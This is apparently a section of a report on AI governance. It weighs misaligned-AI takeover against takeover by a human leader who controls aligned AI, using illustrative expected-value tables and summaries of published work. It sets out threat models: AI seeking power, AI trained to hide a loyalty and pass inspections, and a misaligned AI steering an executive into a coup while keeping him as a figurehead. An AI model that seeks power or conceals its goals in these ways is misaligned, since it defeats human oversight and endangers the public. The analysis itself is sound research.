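Even if checks on a leader fail and governments never agree on a rule that slows down every developer at once, supporters of a single leader could argue that time for safety work is worth having under any leader, because a misaligned AI would be worse than any human ruler. To judge that argument, we have to compare how good or bad the outcomes would be, as well as how likely they are.

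### What slack is worth under each leader

Suppose the leading project can end in two ways. Either alignment succeeds and the world runs on the leader's terms, or alignment fails and a misaligned AI takes over. Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds, V_L the value of a world run on the leader's terms, and V_M the value of the world after a misaligned AI takes over. The expected value of the outcome is

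a × V_L + (1 − a) × V_M

Slack can raise a, and raising a by 0.2 changes the expected value by 0.2 × (V_L − V_M). Slack therefore helps only if V_L is greater than V_M. If the leader's rule would be worse than an AI takeover, successful safety research makes the expected outcome worse.

The table scores outcomes on a scale where 0 is a world with nothing of value left and 100 is a world where nearly everyone is free and lives well. A negative score means a world worse than one that scores 0. An AI takeover scores 10, since it might leave some people alive. The scores are made up, but they show how the leader's character affects the calculation.

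| Leader | V_L | a without slack | a with slack | Value without slack | Value with slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 90 | 50% | 80% | 50 | 74 |
| Self-interested | 50 | 50% | 70% | 30 | 38 |
| Reckless | 60 | 50% | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| Malevolent | −50 | 50% | 80% | −20 | −38 |

The self-interested leader uses only part of the time its lead provides for safety, because it accepts more risk than is good for everyone else. The reckless leader intends no great harm but wastes the time, so having extra time changes nothing. The malevolent leader does the most damage because it is as careful as the trustworthy one.

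The leader's character matters more when alignment is likely to succeed. If the probability of success, a, is 5 percent, replacing the malevolent leader with the trustworthy one raises the expected value by 7 points. If a is 94 percent, the same change raises it by 132 points. Yudkowsky and Soares can care so little about who leads because the difference is small at 5 percent.

### Whether a misaligned AI would take over

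The formula assumes that a misaligned AI always takes over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the weaker claim that the risk is substantial if the AI is better than people at all or nearly all intellectual work. They rely on the argument that power helps with almost any goal.

One objection is that moderate power may serve most goals about as well as total power, without the drawbacks of taking over the world. The two philosophers reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to people, and that some goals have no natural limit. An AI that wants to have fun tonight needs little, but one that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more resources. Even an AI with better ways to reach its goal could also seek power, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

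Another objection is that an AI may have no single overall goal, only a bundle of habits picked up in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such an AI could probably still plan, and that training selects habits because they are useful, so the selected habits may include ways of gaining power. They consider the argument credible but not established.

If some misaligned AIs would merely be unreliable, failure is less bad and slack is worth less. Suppose half of the failures end in a takeover worth 10, and the other half leave a leader whose AI does not work properly, in a world worth 60. Failure is then worth 35 on average. The self-interested leader's use of slack adds 3 points instead of 8, because that leader's rule, worth 50, is now only 15 points better than failure.

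### The bad principal problem

Guest and colleagues use "principal" for the person or organisation an AI acts for. When customers want to misuse an AI and its developer does not, better alignment with the developer protects the public, because the AI refuses more reliably. When the developer wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the misuse easier and safer for the developer.

Small gains in reliability can matter a lot to such a developer. Suppose a plan to spy on a whole population takes ten steps, and the AI has to follow orders at each one. If it follows them 60 percent of the time, the plan has less than a 1 percent chance of working. At 99 percent, the chance is about 90 percent.

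Guest and colleagues propose to keep powerful AI away from malicious people by denying them licences and large computing clusters, and by protecting the weights of other developers' models. These measures work against someone trying to catch up, but do little against a malicious person who already runs the leading project, unless a regulator can still take away its licence or chips.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a possible dilemma in which misaligned AI threatens a takeover by AI, while aligned AI threatens a takeover by whoever controls it. They think that "no human can be trusted with that amount of power" and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. But they conclude that there is a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, since some safety methods might reduce one danger without increasing the other. They recommend more work on AI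 control, meaning measures such as monitoring that limit the damage even a misaligned AI can do, and above all good governance.

### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Many people assume that a human ruler, however bad, would be better than a misaligned AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions this in a short research note that he describes as rough. The argument has six steps:

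1. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards the subtler kinds of selfishness.
2. Developers can train AI to behave well more consistently than a society can train its children. They choose the training data, and they can monitor what an AI does and even what it thinks. Today's models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people.
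3. An average future AI would therefore probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.
4. The averages are the wrong comparison, however, because most people and perhaps most AIs would never seize power. We should compare an AI that would take over with a person who would.
5. A person who would do it is likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. Cruelty for its own sake seems much less likely in an AI.
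6. An AI able to take over would be very competent and would avoid enormous blunders, such as a threat that ends in disaster. A human ruler could avoid them too, but only by following an AI's advice.

Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. If so, V_L in the formula would be lower than V_M for any leader who seizes power, and slack would do harm under such a leader.

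Step 4 could also work against AI. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, so they might vary more widely than human values do. Suppose we score the quality of values, and the scores follow a bell curve in each group. AIs average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, and people average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that only those who score below 30 would seize power, which is 9 percent of each group. The AIs that would seize power then average 16, and the people who would average 23. In this example, AIs have better values than people on average, but those that would seize power have worse values on average than the people who would.

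Davidson considers this possibility but thinks it overstates the problem. Whether someone seizes power depends mainly on whether they respect rules, laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want for the long-term future. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it accept limits, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. If breaking rules had no connection with bad goals, the AIs that took over would still average 70.

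The note's main caveat is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as writing software, which reward steady progress and good use of resources, and spend a smaller share of training on kindness and honesty. An AI trained this way might waste much of the future on things that people see no value in, even if it had no hostility toward people.

### Replies to Davidson

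Critics doubt the evidence from today's models, because a capable AI that aimed to take over would also behave well in training. Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. For example, a system trained to recognise skin tumours learned to look for rulers, because doctors had often photographed tumours with a ruler beside them.

Davidson replies that people and AIs tend to learn the same broad concepts, so an AI's goals would probably be recognisable to us. But "find the ruler" is also a recognisable goal, and a system that pursued it would be useless to a patient. If alignment is hard, an AI takeover is both more likely and worse on average.

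The strongest reason to prefer a human ruler may be that most people want broadly similar things. Davidson grants that most value happiness, love, games and friendship. Even a vain ruler usually wants people to admire him, which requires that some of them survive. An AI with a goal unrelated to these values might have no use for people. If it wiped them out, nobody would be left to put things right, whereas people living under a tyrant might one day be free.

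This argument relies on examples of rulers who needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he could not govern without it. A ruler with capable AI could replace his generals, his workers and even his friends, and might prefer AI companions that always admired him. Nobody has ever held that kind of power, so we can't tell from history how many people he would keep.

Davidson's title claims only that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. That claim is hard to reject, and it is enough to undermine the argument that slack is good under any leader. The stronger claim, that AI takeover would be better on average, seems much less secure because it depends on how systems that don't exist yet will be trained.

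Davidson's comparison also applies only to people who seize power, which a developer that is merely ahead has not done and may never try to do. A self-interested leader who obeys the law but ignores his poorest customers would be much better than the people Davidson has in mind.

### Whether a little goodwill would be enough

A more hopeful argument starts from the wealth that very capable AI could create. Past rulers had to take resources from some people to reward others, and most feared losing their power or their lives. A ruler with obedient AI and no rivals could improve everyone's life with a single instruction while giving up almost nothing. On this view, people's lives would improve even under a ruler who wished them only slightly more good than harm.

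If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger, a ruler who kept 99.9 percent of it could still leave everyone else as much, in total, as the whole world produces today. Davidson argues that callous people often mistreat others because it helps them get ahead, and that a world leader surrounded by abundance has less reason to do so. Such a person could therefore behave better after taking power than before.

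If that is right, V_L might be well above 10 for most selfish people, and the case for a single leader would hold even under many bad leaders. But the argument only works if the leader has some goodwill. People whose work he doesn't need cannot bargain with him, and if he is completely indifferent to them, he may decide that their land has better uses. Wealth may not satisfy him either, since wealthy people today usually want more and share little of what they have with strangers.

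Abundance could also let a ruler who enjoys humiliating people do it to millions, with as little effort as another ruler would spend on feeding them. Even a generous ruler might look after people's health and comfort without letting them choose how to live.

### Malevolent leaders and permanent rule

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine people whose goodwill may be negative. They define malevolence by four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits come in degrees. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a politician's embarrassment, but few would enjoy watching torture. Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits to an extreme degree.

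Political instability and extremist ideology may explain more of the great atrocities than the dictators' personalities do. Historians may also look harder for dark traits in leaders who did terrible things. But some autocrats seem to have been kinder and to have governed better, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. An autocrat's character probably matters, though it is hard to say how much.

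Their worst case is a dictator with aligned AI who also finds a way to live forever, for instance by copying his mind into a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such a person might begin by staging a coup in the country that leads in AI, then use its power to dominate other countries.

How long the tyranny lasts can matter as much as how cruel it is. Suppose life under a tyrant scores −50 and life afterwards scores 80. If the tyranny ends after 50 years, the average over the next thousand years is 73.5. If it never ends, the average stays at −50. Someone who prefers a human tyrant to an AI takeover because people could eventually recover is assuming that the tyrant can die or lose power, but the AI that keeps him in charge might prevent both.

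Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to take more risks than others and to ignore warnings while building advanced AI. If so, the first table presents the malevolent leader's safety work too favorably. Some of these leaders would lose control of their AI before they could rule through it, which would prevent a permanent tyranny but expose the world to an AI takeover.

But some malevolent people are not impulsive. Psychologists mostly study those who end up in prison or in treatment. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous ones have good self-control, avoid detection and may present themselves as selfless, as many dictators have done. Because such a person can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire, Althaus and Baumann want better tests, perhaps including reports from former colleagues. In the table, the leader who raises a to 80 percent is a patient person of this kind.

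### Seizing power uses up the slack

A leader can use his lead to work on safety, but a leader who seizes power has to rely on his AI in ways that make it harder to ensure the AI is safe. If he gives the AI a hidden loyalty, he has to train it to conceal its goals and pass inspections meant to detect that loyalty. If he deploys it in the army quickly, he skips some of the tests. He may also follow its plans without fully understanding them. Most of his staff would oppose the coup, so he cannot ask them to check whether the AI is loyal to him.

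Suppose slack has raised a from 50 to 80 percent, but relying on the AI for a coup creates a 30 percent chance that a hidden misalignment gets through that the normal checks would have caught. The chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, which leaves 6 of the 30 points that slack added.

The leader also loses the freedom to go slowly. Each month of preparation gives an employee or official another chance to discover the plot, so the leader hurries even without rivals.

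A misaligned AI might encourage an ambitious executive to take over a country, offer him the means to do it, and use him to gain control of the army and ministries. Similarly, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with the help of local peoples who wanted to defeat it, and many of them then came under Spanish rule.

If a coup succeeds and the AI then obeys its new ruler, that is some evidence that alignment has worked, since the AI had an excellent chance to keep power for itself. The evidence is imperfect because the AI might be keeping the ruler as a figurehead while he is useful to it.

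A patient leader could avoid most of this by finishing the safety work first and seizing power years later. The slack claim would then hold, but the world would still end up under his rule.

### Bad leaders against several developers

So far the formula has compared a leader with slack to the same leader without it. The case for a single leader needs a further comparison, with a world in which several developers keep one another in check. Let b be the chance that alignment succeeds in that world and V_S the value of the world if it does. The single leader is better only if

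a × (V_L − V_M) > b × (V_S − V_M)

V_L must therefore keep at least b/a of V_S's advantage over an AI takeover. If several developers have half the leader's chance of success, the leader's world must keep at least half of that advantage.

Let V_S, the value of a world with several developers, be 70, because they might fight each other or one of them might still seize power. A world under a self-interested leader, at 50, is 40 points better than an AI takeover, while a world with several developers is 60 points better. The self-interested leader therefore keeps two thirds of the advantage over a takeover. Whether that is enough to justify having a single leader depends on the danger of a takeover.

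The table uses three levels of danger from earlier in the report. The severe and moderate cases come from Gan's model of three racing labs, in which their common rule stands in for a lone lab. The low case is the example of a merger that removes a fifth of an 8 percent risk.

| Danger with several developers | b | a | Fraction the leader must keep | Value, several developers | Value, self-interested leader |
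|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (75%) | 25% | 94% | 27% | 25 | 48 |
| Moderate (25%) | 75% | 96% | 78% | 55 | 48 |
| Low (8%) | 92% | 94% | 98% | 65 | 47 |

The self-interested leader is better only when the danger is severe. When the danger is low, slack can prevent little harm, so people give up checks on power for almost no benefit. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should therefore be wary of even a moderately selfish single leader.

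A reckless leader does worse. In the earlier example, a reckless developer's system had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With a V_L of 60, the value is 35 if that developer leads alone. If two careful developers join it, the value is 34 when any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and about 70 when one aligned system can protect everyone. So removing the careful rivals gains almost nothing in the first case and loses half the value in the second. Pressure from the race might make the careful developers less careful, which would narrow the gap between 35 and 70.

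A malevolent developer would also make a world with several developers worse, so suppose V_S falls to 40. With b at 50 percent, having several developers is then worth 25, compared with −38 if he leads alone. If he wants to dominate people but not to hurt them, his rule might score 20 instead. His leading alone would then be slightly better than having several developers when the danger is severe (19 against 17.5) and worse when b is 50 percent and a is 80 percent (18 against 25). If he is cruel, his leading alone is worse at any level of danger, because V_L is below V_M, which makes the left-hand side of the inequality negative.

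### The version that survives

The narrowest version of the case that holds up is that a close race is worse than a temporary lead held by a selfish but well-informed developer, if misaligned AI is very dangerous and time makes it much safer. It needs five conditions:

- Several developers in a race would probably cause a catastrophe, and safety research can greatly reduce that risk within the length of the lead.
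- The leader believes in the danger and knows that it is ahead, which rules out a reckless leader.
- Life on the leader's terms would be clearly better than an AI takeover, which rules out a cruel one.
- Other people can still remove the leader, and the lead ends before the leader can make its power permanent.
- Governments cannot make all the developers slow down together. In Gan's model, a common rule makes AI as safe as a lone lab would, without giving one developer all the power.

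The third condition is the hardest to check, because a malevolent person may look exactly like a selfish one until he has power. Suppose that in the severe case people choose a leader who seems merely selfish, but there is a probability q that he is malevolent and his rule would score −50. The expected value of choosing him is then 47.6 − 94q, which is higher than the 25 for several developers if q is below about 24 percent.

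Members of the AI Futures Project guess there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that an AI company's chief executive becomes dictator, if no AI takes over first. That range is below 24 percent, and some of those dictators might not be cruel. But a single leader with no rivals would find it easier to become a dictator, so their chance could be higher.

The threshold also depends heavily on how bad the worst rule could be. If the worst rule scored −1,000, to represent endless torture on a huge scale, q would have to be below about 2.3 percent. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of misaligned AI and about the leader's probable character, yet disagree about whether to accept him, because one thinks a permanent sadistic tyranny is twenty times worse than the other does.
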